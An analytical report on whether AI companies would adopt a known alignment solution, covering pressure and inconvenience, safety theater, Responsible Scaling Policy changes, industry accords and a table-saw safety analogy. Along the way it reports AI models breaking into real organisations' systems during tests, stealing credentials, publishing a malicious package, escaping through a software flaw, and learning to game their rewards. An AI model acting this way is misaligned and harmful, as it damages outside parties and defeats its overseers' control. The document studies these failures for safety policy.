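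In an online Q&A, Redwood Research offered a simple model in which a developer builds aligned AI if the pressure to use reliable techniques is greater than the inconvenience. That pressure can come from the company's leaders and employees. Redwood compared it with the pressure that makes companies spend money on animal welfare, the environment or workforce diversity.

A technique can be inconvenient even if it carries no alignment tax, meaning that a developer who uses it can train just as fast and sell just as good a product.

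| Source of inconvenience | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tools | Engineers have to rewrite their training code in Haskell, a language less prone to bugs, although nearly all machine-learning software is for Python |
| Complicated procedures | The technique adds steps and moving parts that someone has to keep working |
| Unfamiliar work | The technique needs many human judges, whom machine-learning researchers find annoying to manage |
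| Independent criticism | The company needs a capable internal team that attacks its systems, and has to take that team's objections seriously |

The Haskell example is deliberately silly, but the last two describe real organisations. Frontier developers are good at machine learning, running huge computer systems and raising money, but alignment may need quite different skills.

Redwood thought a developer was unlikely to ignore an easy technique out of pure indifference, because determined outsiders could persuade basically every existing lab to do fairly easy things. It took more seriously the possibility that a developer would care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient. Much applied alignment research is meant to prevent this. Even heavy pressure might fail to get a developer to adopt a technique that would make it uncompetitive, but a technique with little overhead can't have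 that effect.

The model gives no units for pressure or inconvenience, so it can't predict what a particular company will do. It does suggest why adoption might not last. Engineers face the inconvenience every time they train a system, while pressure may fade as people forget the last accident.

Besides inconvenience, pride could discourage a lab from adopting a technique. One participant in an online discussion of adoption complained that labs prefer their own techniques to the best published ones. The same person later concluded that labs will use outside work if it is good enough and its inventors find a way to explain it.

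### Measures that satisfy critics

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, examined the sources of pressure more closely in Redwood's 2026 *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Safety researchers often assume that a developer has a safety budget, the amount of usefulness it will sacrifice for safety, and uses it on the measures that remove the most risk for the least sacrifice. Under this assumption, researchers can help by inventing better measures or persuading the developer to enlarge the budget.

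Shlegeris thinks this describes a "rushed reasonable developer" well. Such a developer shares the researchers' worries but can't slow down. It might have a rival a year behind, for example, and believe that disaster would follow if the rival caught up. It would want a cheap alignment technique as soon as it heard of one. Making the developer more powerful could even make it safer, because it would have room to be more cautious, although some of its advances would leak to rivals.

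A developer with "limited political will" gives these risks a much lower priority and acts largely because other people push it to. A safety budget still works if those people understand the risks. Valuable employees who might quit, for instance, can choose which measures to ask for and check whether the company keeps its promises. The budget fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the company then does as little as it can to satisfy them.

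Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a technique that would halve the risk of a disaster but that only specialists can assess. For $2 million, it could instead publish a safety report and open a hotline, which would remove 1 per cent of the risk and satisfy most critics. A rushed reasonable developer with $10 million to spend would buy the technique, but a company that wants the criticism to stop would choose the report and hotline, the kind of effort Shlegeris calls "safety theater". If the critics grew louder and the company raised its spending to $10 million, it might buy four more such packages and still remove only about 5 per cent of the risk.

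A legal limit on total risk would leave a company free to choose the most effective measures, but Shlegeris doubts that governments will set a meaningful one. He expects companies to run perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent risk of AI takeover each year, and a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a limit. If a company were certified as below the limit, he would therefore suspect that the assessment was inaccurate.

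Shlegeris advises campaigners to consider how easily people can understand a demand, who will support it, and whether outsiders can check the result. He has favoured AI control, which means safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to defeat them, partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably than alignment. An alignment technique would be harder to campaign for in this respect, since so few people could verify it. But if the technique were famous, campaigners could demand that companies use it, which is much simpler than demanding that they "reduce the risk" and harder to satisfy with a token measure such as a hotline.

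### What companies would do with capable AI

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that companies will put enough effort into alignment even when labor becomes cheap. Many plans for building superintelligence, including those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, rely on AI systems of about human ability to do much of the alignment research. Dickens points out that the companies already employ many people and assign most of them to making AI more capable. He expects them to use their AI workers the same way, because the leading company will have a rival a few months behind and will say, as it does today, that it can't spare the effort.

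Companies could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that they will change their priorities when the danger is near. Dickens would find this easier to believe if the companies put safety first now.

One reply to Dickens was that keeping a constant share of researchers on alignment might be enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 50 of them work on alignment. If AI gives it the equivalent of 100,000 researchers and it keeps the same proportions, 5,000 will work on alignment. The other 95,000 will work on making AI more capable, so the outcome depends on which kind of work benefits more from the extra labour. Capability research might benefit less because it is more likely to run short of computing power.

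This reply is stronger when somebody has already found the solution. Adapting a working technique to the next model should take less labour than inventing one, and a small share of an enormous workforce could probably manage it. Dickens's argument still applies when the work requires something AI labour can't supply, such as a few weeks' delay before a launch.

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, calls the existential risk from misalignment "very elastic", meaning that it depends heavily on how much effort people make. He puts the risk at 75 per cent for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, which is the figure Gan used. According to Transformer, he thinks political will for international coordination, with significant investment in safety, could reduce it to 7 per cent.

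Greenblatt also describes what trying less would look like. In his Plan C, a leading company uses its own short lead for safety work, then quickly hands over to AI systems in a way that may be "janky". In Plan D, the company barely supports the work, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.

The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and they don't separate the value of finding techniques from the value of using them. A known solution would supply much of what the extra effort is meant to find, so the gap between 7 and 75 per cent probably overstates how much willingness would matter once a solution was known. Convenience would matter most under Plan D, where a handful of employees would have to introduce the technique with little help. Shlegeris still thinks that a few insiders "implementing cheap techniques" could prevent a good deal of risk, although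 he now emphasises pushing companies to make larger sacrifices more than he did before.

### Precautions the companies knew about

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Claude's task in the tests, built by an outside firm called Irregular, was to find a piece of information hidden on fictional computers. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

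In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic lists ordinary precautions that would probably have helped: checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during it, and reading more of the records afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Within weeks of the discovery, it had built a system that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and had asked outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation.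 Neither company had known that the environment was open, and the speed of the repair suggests that expense had not been the obstacle.

Isolation would have prevented the break-ins without making Claude aligned. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but concluded in September that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The incidents matter for adoption because a company that takes safety seriously failed to carry out a precaution it believed in.

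Anthropic's training provides a closer parallel to an alignment technique. The company tries hard not to train its models on their written reasoning, because doing so could teach them to hide what they are really thinking. In the spring of 2026, it discovered that software misconfigurations had caused some training runs to do this by accident. It was also creating training environments faster than it could check them for tasks that rewarded cheating. Automated monitors flagged some bad environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. A company that adopted a new alignment technique under these conditions could easily have applied it to most of its training while believing it had covered everything.

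The New York Times reported a more deliberate failure at OpenAI, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). According to the article, two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

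An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its AI development (杨, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 2026). In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

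The Times based its account on emails its reporters saw and on unnamed employees. The account does not establish whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so a monitor would have had to detect the escape as it happened. The executives' reported reason is still revealing because it concerned the release date, not whether monitoring works.

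The two companies would need different remedies. If the Times account is right, stronger pressure on OpenAI's executives might have changed their answer. Pressure would have helped less at Anthropic, where nobody had refused the precautions. Anthropic needed better procedures to ensure that someone took them.

### The table-saw brake

The table saw industry has not generally adopted a working safety technique that has been available in saws sold in the United States since 2004. A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it. The company SawStop invented a saw that senses when skin touches the blade and brakes it almost at once.

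*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, gives evidence that the brake works. When the commission's staff pushed an artificial finger into the blade of a SawStop saw, the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep. The commission estimated that table-saw blades cause about 49,000 medically treated injuries a year, roughly 9 per cent of them amputations, at a total cost to society of $3.97 billion.

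The brake is expensive for buyers, but it would save society more than it costs. The cheapest SawStop saw cost $900, while ordinary small saws started at $139. The commission assumed that the technology would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, which would be worth $3,153 over the life of a small saw. Even if the brake accounted for the whole $761 difference in price, the benefit would be about four times the cost.

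The commission identified 23 suppliers of table saws and knew of only three that had ever offered such a system in the United States. SawStop had sought to license its invention to the large manufacturers since 2000. It alleged in court that manufacturers agreed at a meeting in October 2001 that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would, and that several then stalled or abandoned their negotiations, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage (2015). Such a pact would have made commercial sense, because a single saw with a brake makes every saw without one look dangerous.

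No court established whether the pact existed. In 2015, an appeals court found that SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy to manipulate safety standards (Justia, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2015). The manufacturers won the rest of the case because SawStop had sued too late (Justia, *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018).

The industry did adopt a different measure, an improved blade guard that its voluntary standard required from 2010. Users can remove the guard, and many do. The commission found no significant fall in injuries between 2010 and 2021. In one of its studies, the risk was about seven times as high on saws without the new guard, but that study covered a single year, and more careful people may have bought the newer saws. In 2015 and 2016, proposals to add the brake's level of protection to the voluntary standards failed in ballots. Much as Shlegeris would expect, an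 industry under pressure accepted the measure that was easier to fit, with little sign that it reduced injuries.

The inventor's patents also stopped a rival from selling a similar saw. Bosch sold a saw with its own system, which did about as well as SawStop's in the commission's tests. SawStop complained that Bosch had infringed its patents, and in January 2017 a US trade agency barred Bosch from importing the saw. An alignment solution might face the same problem if its inventor patented it, but not if anyone may use it.

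SawStop's founders asked the commission for a mandatory standard in April 2003. The commission opened a rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017, and proposed a revised one in 2023, which it expected to bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Critics objected that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. The commission replied that manufacturers could use any system that limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres.

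In August 2025, under new leadership, the commission announced that it would drop the proposal along with several others. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) gives reasons for dropping the group, including unnecessary costs, less consumer choice and harm to competition. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also called for an end to the table-saw proposal, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), more than 22 years after the petition. At the 2017 injury rate, table saws would have injured about a million Americans in that time.

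The comparison with AI is imperfect. Saw buyers have more reason to demand a brake than an AI company's customers have to demand protection from a catastrophe, because the brake protects the buyers' own fingers. But an AI developer's leaders have more reason to adopt a safety technique than saw manufacturers do, because they could die in a disaster that their own system caused, while a saw accident injures the customer.

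### Reasons to expect better

The main reply to the sceptics is based on that personal danger. In the discussion about labs and outside techniques, another participant guessed that lab leaders have enough private doubts to adopt an effective alignment method if offered one, especially if its inventors did not insist on credit. This participant thought it would be easy to reach a 60 per cent chance that the leading lab would adopt it.

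Some of these doubts are public. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. In the two-developer game, a developer that put the danger at 25 per cent would adopt a technique that cut its chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent, whatever its rival did. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". These two statements are weaker evidence, because companies have legal reasons to list risks in a prospectus and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

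A leader's fears also have to reach whoever makes the decision. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees told the Times that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

Employees could push a company to adopt the technique when its leaders do not. They understand the technology, are hard to replace, and can see whether the technique is in use. But speaking up may be risky. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three former employees believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say.

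The best evidence against the sceptics is what companies have given up when no law required it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of them for problems, and returned those to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This was before anyone discovered the break-ins. The reassignment suggests that a company can shift its workforce towards safety for a while, which Dickens doubts.

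Anthropic is describing its own conduct, and it also had commercial reasons, since a model that cheats is a worse product and a stolen model helps competitors. OpenAI gave up more when it paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did so only after its agents had attacked other organisations. Still, both companies accepted delays while their rivals kept working, so there is a fair chance that either would adopt a technique that took a few days or weeks to apply.

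Applying a technique everywhere it is needed is the harder problem. Despite a great effort in the spring, Anthropic overlooked the outside tests in which Claude was breaking into real systems. Its repair of the training software suggests a possible remedy. Every environment now has to meet an agreed specification, and technical safeguards make it harder to train on a model's reasoning by mistake. If engineers could build an alignment technique into shared training code in the same way, hurried teams would not have to decide each time whether to use it. Otherwise, every team and contractor would have to remember it, and some would probably forget, even in a company that wanted the technique.

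## What developers have promised to do when rivals do less

The leading developers have published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and several of these policies cover cases where a rival takes fewer precautions. The policies don't bind a company as a contract would, because it can rewrite them. But the exceptions in them are useful evidence of how developers expect to act, since a company that expected to keep a promise under any competition would have little reason to write an exception into it.

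A developer can promise to take a precaution whatever its rivals do, promise to take it only if they do too, or announce it as a goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes all three. Anthropic says that, regardless of what anyone else does, it will keep its current protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It would delay a model for safety in certain situations that depend on its competitors. It lists its goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and calls them "not hard commitments".

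Anthropic's unconditional promises on alignment are mostly about measuring and reporting. It promises to describe its AI systems' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. It also recommends that every developer of AI systems with sensitive access and some capacity for deception make a strong argument that those systems will not carry out sabotage leading to catastrophe. Anthropic expects to do this itself but does not guarantee it. A known alignment solution would make the argument much easier to write, but Anthropic has not promised unconditionally to use one.

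A goal can still influence what a company does. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own misuse filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, with "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require holding back a model while a rival moved ahead.

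### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, points out that a footnote always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, published in October 2024, extended it to ordinary competitors. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

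Anthropic changed some smaller promises shortly before they would have applied. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, because it thought dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. On 14 May 2025, it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, reasoning that few employees could do so and that the threats it had in mind did not depend on insiders. It put that standard into effect the same month. Both reasons may be sound, but a developer that had agreed to use an alignment technique could narrow its promise in the same way when it had to do the work.

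Anthropic did carry out the rest of the standard, including the misuse filters that at first raised the cost of running Claude by almost a quarter. In a post on the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build them. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version. A written promise can therefore lead a company to accept a considerable expense, at least when the expense does not threaten its competitive position.

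Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were laxer, but now starts from more modest ones and will add stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could lead to much the same behaviour if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing, but they differ when it doesn't. A company unsure whether its rivals were using an alignment technique would have used it under the old policy but might not under the new one. Such uncertainty will be common because rivals find it hard to check on each other.

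### The case for making safety conditional

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused to add safeguards and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

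It gives other reasons too. The capability levels turned out to be much harder to recognise than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thinks that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

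Most of these difficulties would be smaller if an alignment solution were already known. A company could say when a pause to apply the solution would end, whereas a pause to wait for someone to invent an adequate safeguard might last years. The company would not need a government's help to apply the solution. It might still be unsure whether its models were dangerous enough to need it, and it would still lose time to a rival that skipped it.

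Williams and Freund viewed Anthropic's new policy rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to maintain a promise one won't honor. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they also argue that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have been a believable warning to governments, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high while justifying deployment won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

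The change troubled Williams and Freund less partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the new policy gives a more accurate but discouraging picture of what to expect. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction, arguing in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws requiring only transparency are no longer sufficient.

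The new policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, the risk its systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Suppose three developers each build a system with a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total chance is 87.5 per cent. If one of them adopts an alignment solution, the total falls to 75 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that adopting alone would remove only 12.5 percentage points of risk, even though its own system is as likely as not to cause a catastrophe. If all three reason this way, none may adopt. To guard against misuse of this argument, Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in its governance, to approve any decision in which marginal risk plays a major part.

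### Matching a safer rival

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company would do in three competitive situations. The policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, in force since July, as current.

In two of the situations, Anthropic promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company is close to this threshold. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not overall ability.

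The table applies the policy to an alignment technique that would take Anthropic three months to add to a model. The appendix does not list the situation in the last row.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised | Likely result for the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has a significant lead | It waits the three months if its lead is long enough |
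| Every rival with a highly capable model, now or soon, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good overall | It waits the three months, unless other measures make up the difference |
| One rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at comparable cost | To make "a significant effort" to match the result, but not necessarily to delay | It works on the technique and may release models without it in the meantime |
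| The race is close and no rival uses the technique | Nothing specific | It decides for itself |

Anthropic calls the situation in the third row "general upleveling". The clause covering it is the most relevant to whether a known solution would spread, because it applies to a single better safeguard and does not require every competitor to behave well. Williams and Freund welcome the clause as support for a race to the top and urge other companies to copy it.

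The clause applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has put the safeguard into use. If a university published the technique and no company had yet applied it, the clause would not apply, however convincing the paper was. If OpenAI invented the technique and used it, the clause would apply as soon as Anthropic could confirm this. The clause can therefore help a technique spread after one company adopts it, but it gives no company a reason to adopt it first.

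The requirement of comparable cost could excuse Anthropic from the clause if the technique suited its rival's systems better. Suppose the rival had designed its training around the technique and was delayed by only one month, while Anthropic would be delayed by three. Anthropic could reasonably say that the cost was not comparable, even though a three-month delay might be worth accepting to prevent a disaster. The clause compares the two companies' costs but does not account for how much harm the safeguard would prevent.

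If the burden is comparable, Anthropic still keeps the right not to delay, and this technique requires a delay. Engineers could meet the promise in good faith by preparing the technique for the next model while the company released the present one on schedule. That would be a significant effort but not full adoption. If the next model came six months later, an unaligned system would be in use for those six months. The same clause would probably be enough to secure adoption of a technique that took three days to apply.

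Similar promises by several companies could reinforce one another. Suppose three companies with highly capable models had all accepted Anthropic's terms, and one adopted the technique. The other two would each have to make a significant effort to match it. If one of them succeeded, the last would have to delay until it caught up, because all its rivals would have strong safety measures. But a company would not have to delay if even one of its relevant competitors held out, because Anthropic's terms require delay only when all of them have such measures.

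The appendix sets out a minimum. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

### Exceptions at other companies

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI set requirements for its own models but reserved the right to adjust them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the real-world danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also stay more protective than the rival.

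If OpenAI had made an alignment technique one of its requirements, one careless release by another developer could allow OpenAI to drop it. The conditions would prevent OpenAI from abandoning its safeguards secretly or entirely, but it could meet the last condition with a cheaper partial technique, as long as the rival's safeguards were weaker still. OpenAI's safeguards could therefore weaken as the worst rival's did.

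In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to all developers, argued that they would protect society only if every relevant organisation provided similar protection, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. This reasoning is correct for safeguards against theft, because thieves will steal whichever model is easiest to steal. It is weaker for alignment, because an aligned model removes one source of danger even if others remain.

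In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophic attacks. The framework had no separate clause about rivals, but under this wording the promise would not apply if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and set no limit for models with aims of their own.

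xAI did set such a limit in August 2025, and the limit did not vary with what rivals did. It would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. That is so loose that a company could meet it without a solution to alignment. A strict promise that depends on rivals may therefore protect people better than an unconditional one that demands little.

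### A delay that no rival had matched

Anthropic has recently done more than its written promises about competitors seem to require. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he called six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

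Anthropic's six-week delay in releasing its next model is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer would give up time for alignment without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A technique that took three months would need a delay twice as long, which would use up most or all of the lead Amodei describes. But Anthropic accepted the six weeks for improvements of uncertain value, and it would have a better reason to wait for a technique it knew would work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and is moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work.

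Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement, so investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. One morning's trading is weak evidence of anything more, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had circulated that weekend.

The same announcement suggests how much less a company will do alone than it would like everyone to do. Amodei proposed a law under which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. If Anthropic treated an alignment technique the same way, it might begin with a reduced version and call for a law requiring the full one.

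Critics doubt that such decisions are reliable. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests, and that outside pressure occasionally leaves it little choice. In September, after an earlier change of pace at Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

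### Promises made together

Developers have also tried to act jointly in 2026, but so far they have agreed more on the problem than on what each must do. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a shared, verifiable way for all developers to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company had in mind the point at which AI systems improve themselves faster than society can manage the consequences. Anthropic said its research institute would help build the necessary systems, but did not specify how. OpenAI had published a different view the day before, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

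Both positions are reasonable, but each lets a company put off a burdensome step. Anthropic can wait for a mechanism that doesn't exist yet, and OpenAI can wait for a government to act.

In July, employees went further than their employers had. All but 18 of the 1,134 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July worked at four companies: 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was near the top of the list. The statement committed no company to anything, but it showed leaders at several rivals that many of their own researchers would support shared restraint. If the signatories also wanted a known alignment technique adopted, they would be well placed to press for it and to notice if their company skipped it. Support was uneven, though, and 267 signatories withheld their names.

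The companies themselves made a joint promise on 29 September, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

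1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

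These terms would make a known alignment technique harder to ignore. An auditor who found that a model was misaligned would report it to directors who were responsible for getting the problem fixed and knew that a fix existed. But a company could monitor alignment without achieving it, and the accord does not specify a technique or a minimum level of safety. The auditors report to each company's board, so a rival might never learn what they found.

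The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In Gan's model, an agreement like this does not reduce what each lab can gain from moving fast.

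A promise without a penalty can be enough when each company would rather adopt the technique if it could count on the others to do the same, as in the middle range of the two-developer game. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings would be a natural place to agree that everyone will use a known technique, as far as competition law allows. But a company that expected to gain by skipping the technique even when its rivals used it could sign the accord, attend the meetings and still skip it.

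### How companies kept earlier promises

Companies made an earlier set of promises to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did especially badly on protecting their trained models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some may have had good security that they kept quiet about, so the scores measure only what outsiders could confirm, including rivals deciding whether to trust a promise.

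Companies have a better record of publishing policies, which takes little effort and is easy for anyone to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to Williams and Freund, 11 companies have now followed Anthropic in adopting one. xAI released a draft on time, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and published it that August.

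Using an alignment technique would take substantial resources and be hard for outsiders to see, and the closest precedent is discouraging. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Although OpenAI had made the promise publicly, only people inside the company could see how it was using its computing power.

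## Rival states, open models and hold-outs

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Even if they all used a known alignment technique on every system, a Chinese company, a secret government project or a small group retraining a published model might not use it. The harm a hold-out could do depends on what one unaligned system could achieve among many aligned ones.

### How many developers must adopt

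If one unaligned superintelligence anywhere is enough for disaster, every developer able to build one has to use the technique. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold roughly this view. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that such a system could permanently disempower humanity, so a halt in development must extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

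Scher and colleagues want a halt because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Even if somebody did, the estimates by Scher and colleagues would give a rough idea of how soon hold-outs would matter. Universal adoption also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently has a 95 per cent chance of adopting the technique, the chance that all adopt it is 86 per cent with three developers and 36 per cent with 20.

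Governments could at least find most hold-outs, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues propose tracing chips through supply chains, electricity use and inspections, and banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored buildings. Their plan uses this system to stop large training runs, but if an alignment solution were known, governments could use it to find the developers who needed the solution and let them continue once they had adopted it. The system would become less effective as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips.

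In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which one mine can endanger all the runners. In his account, not every developer has to be cautious. The cautious ones need enough combined power to "contain" the others, either by keeping them from deploying misaligned systems or by keeping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

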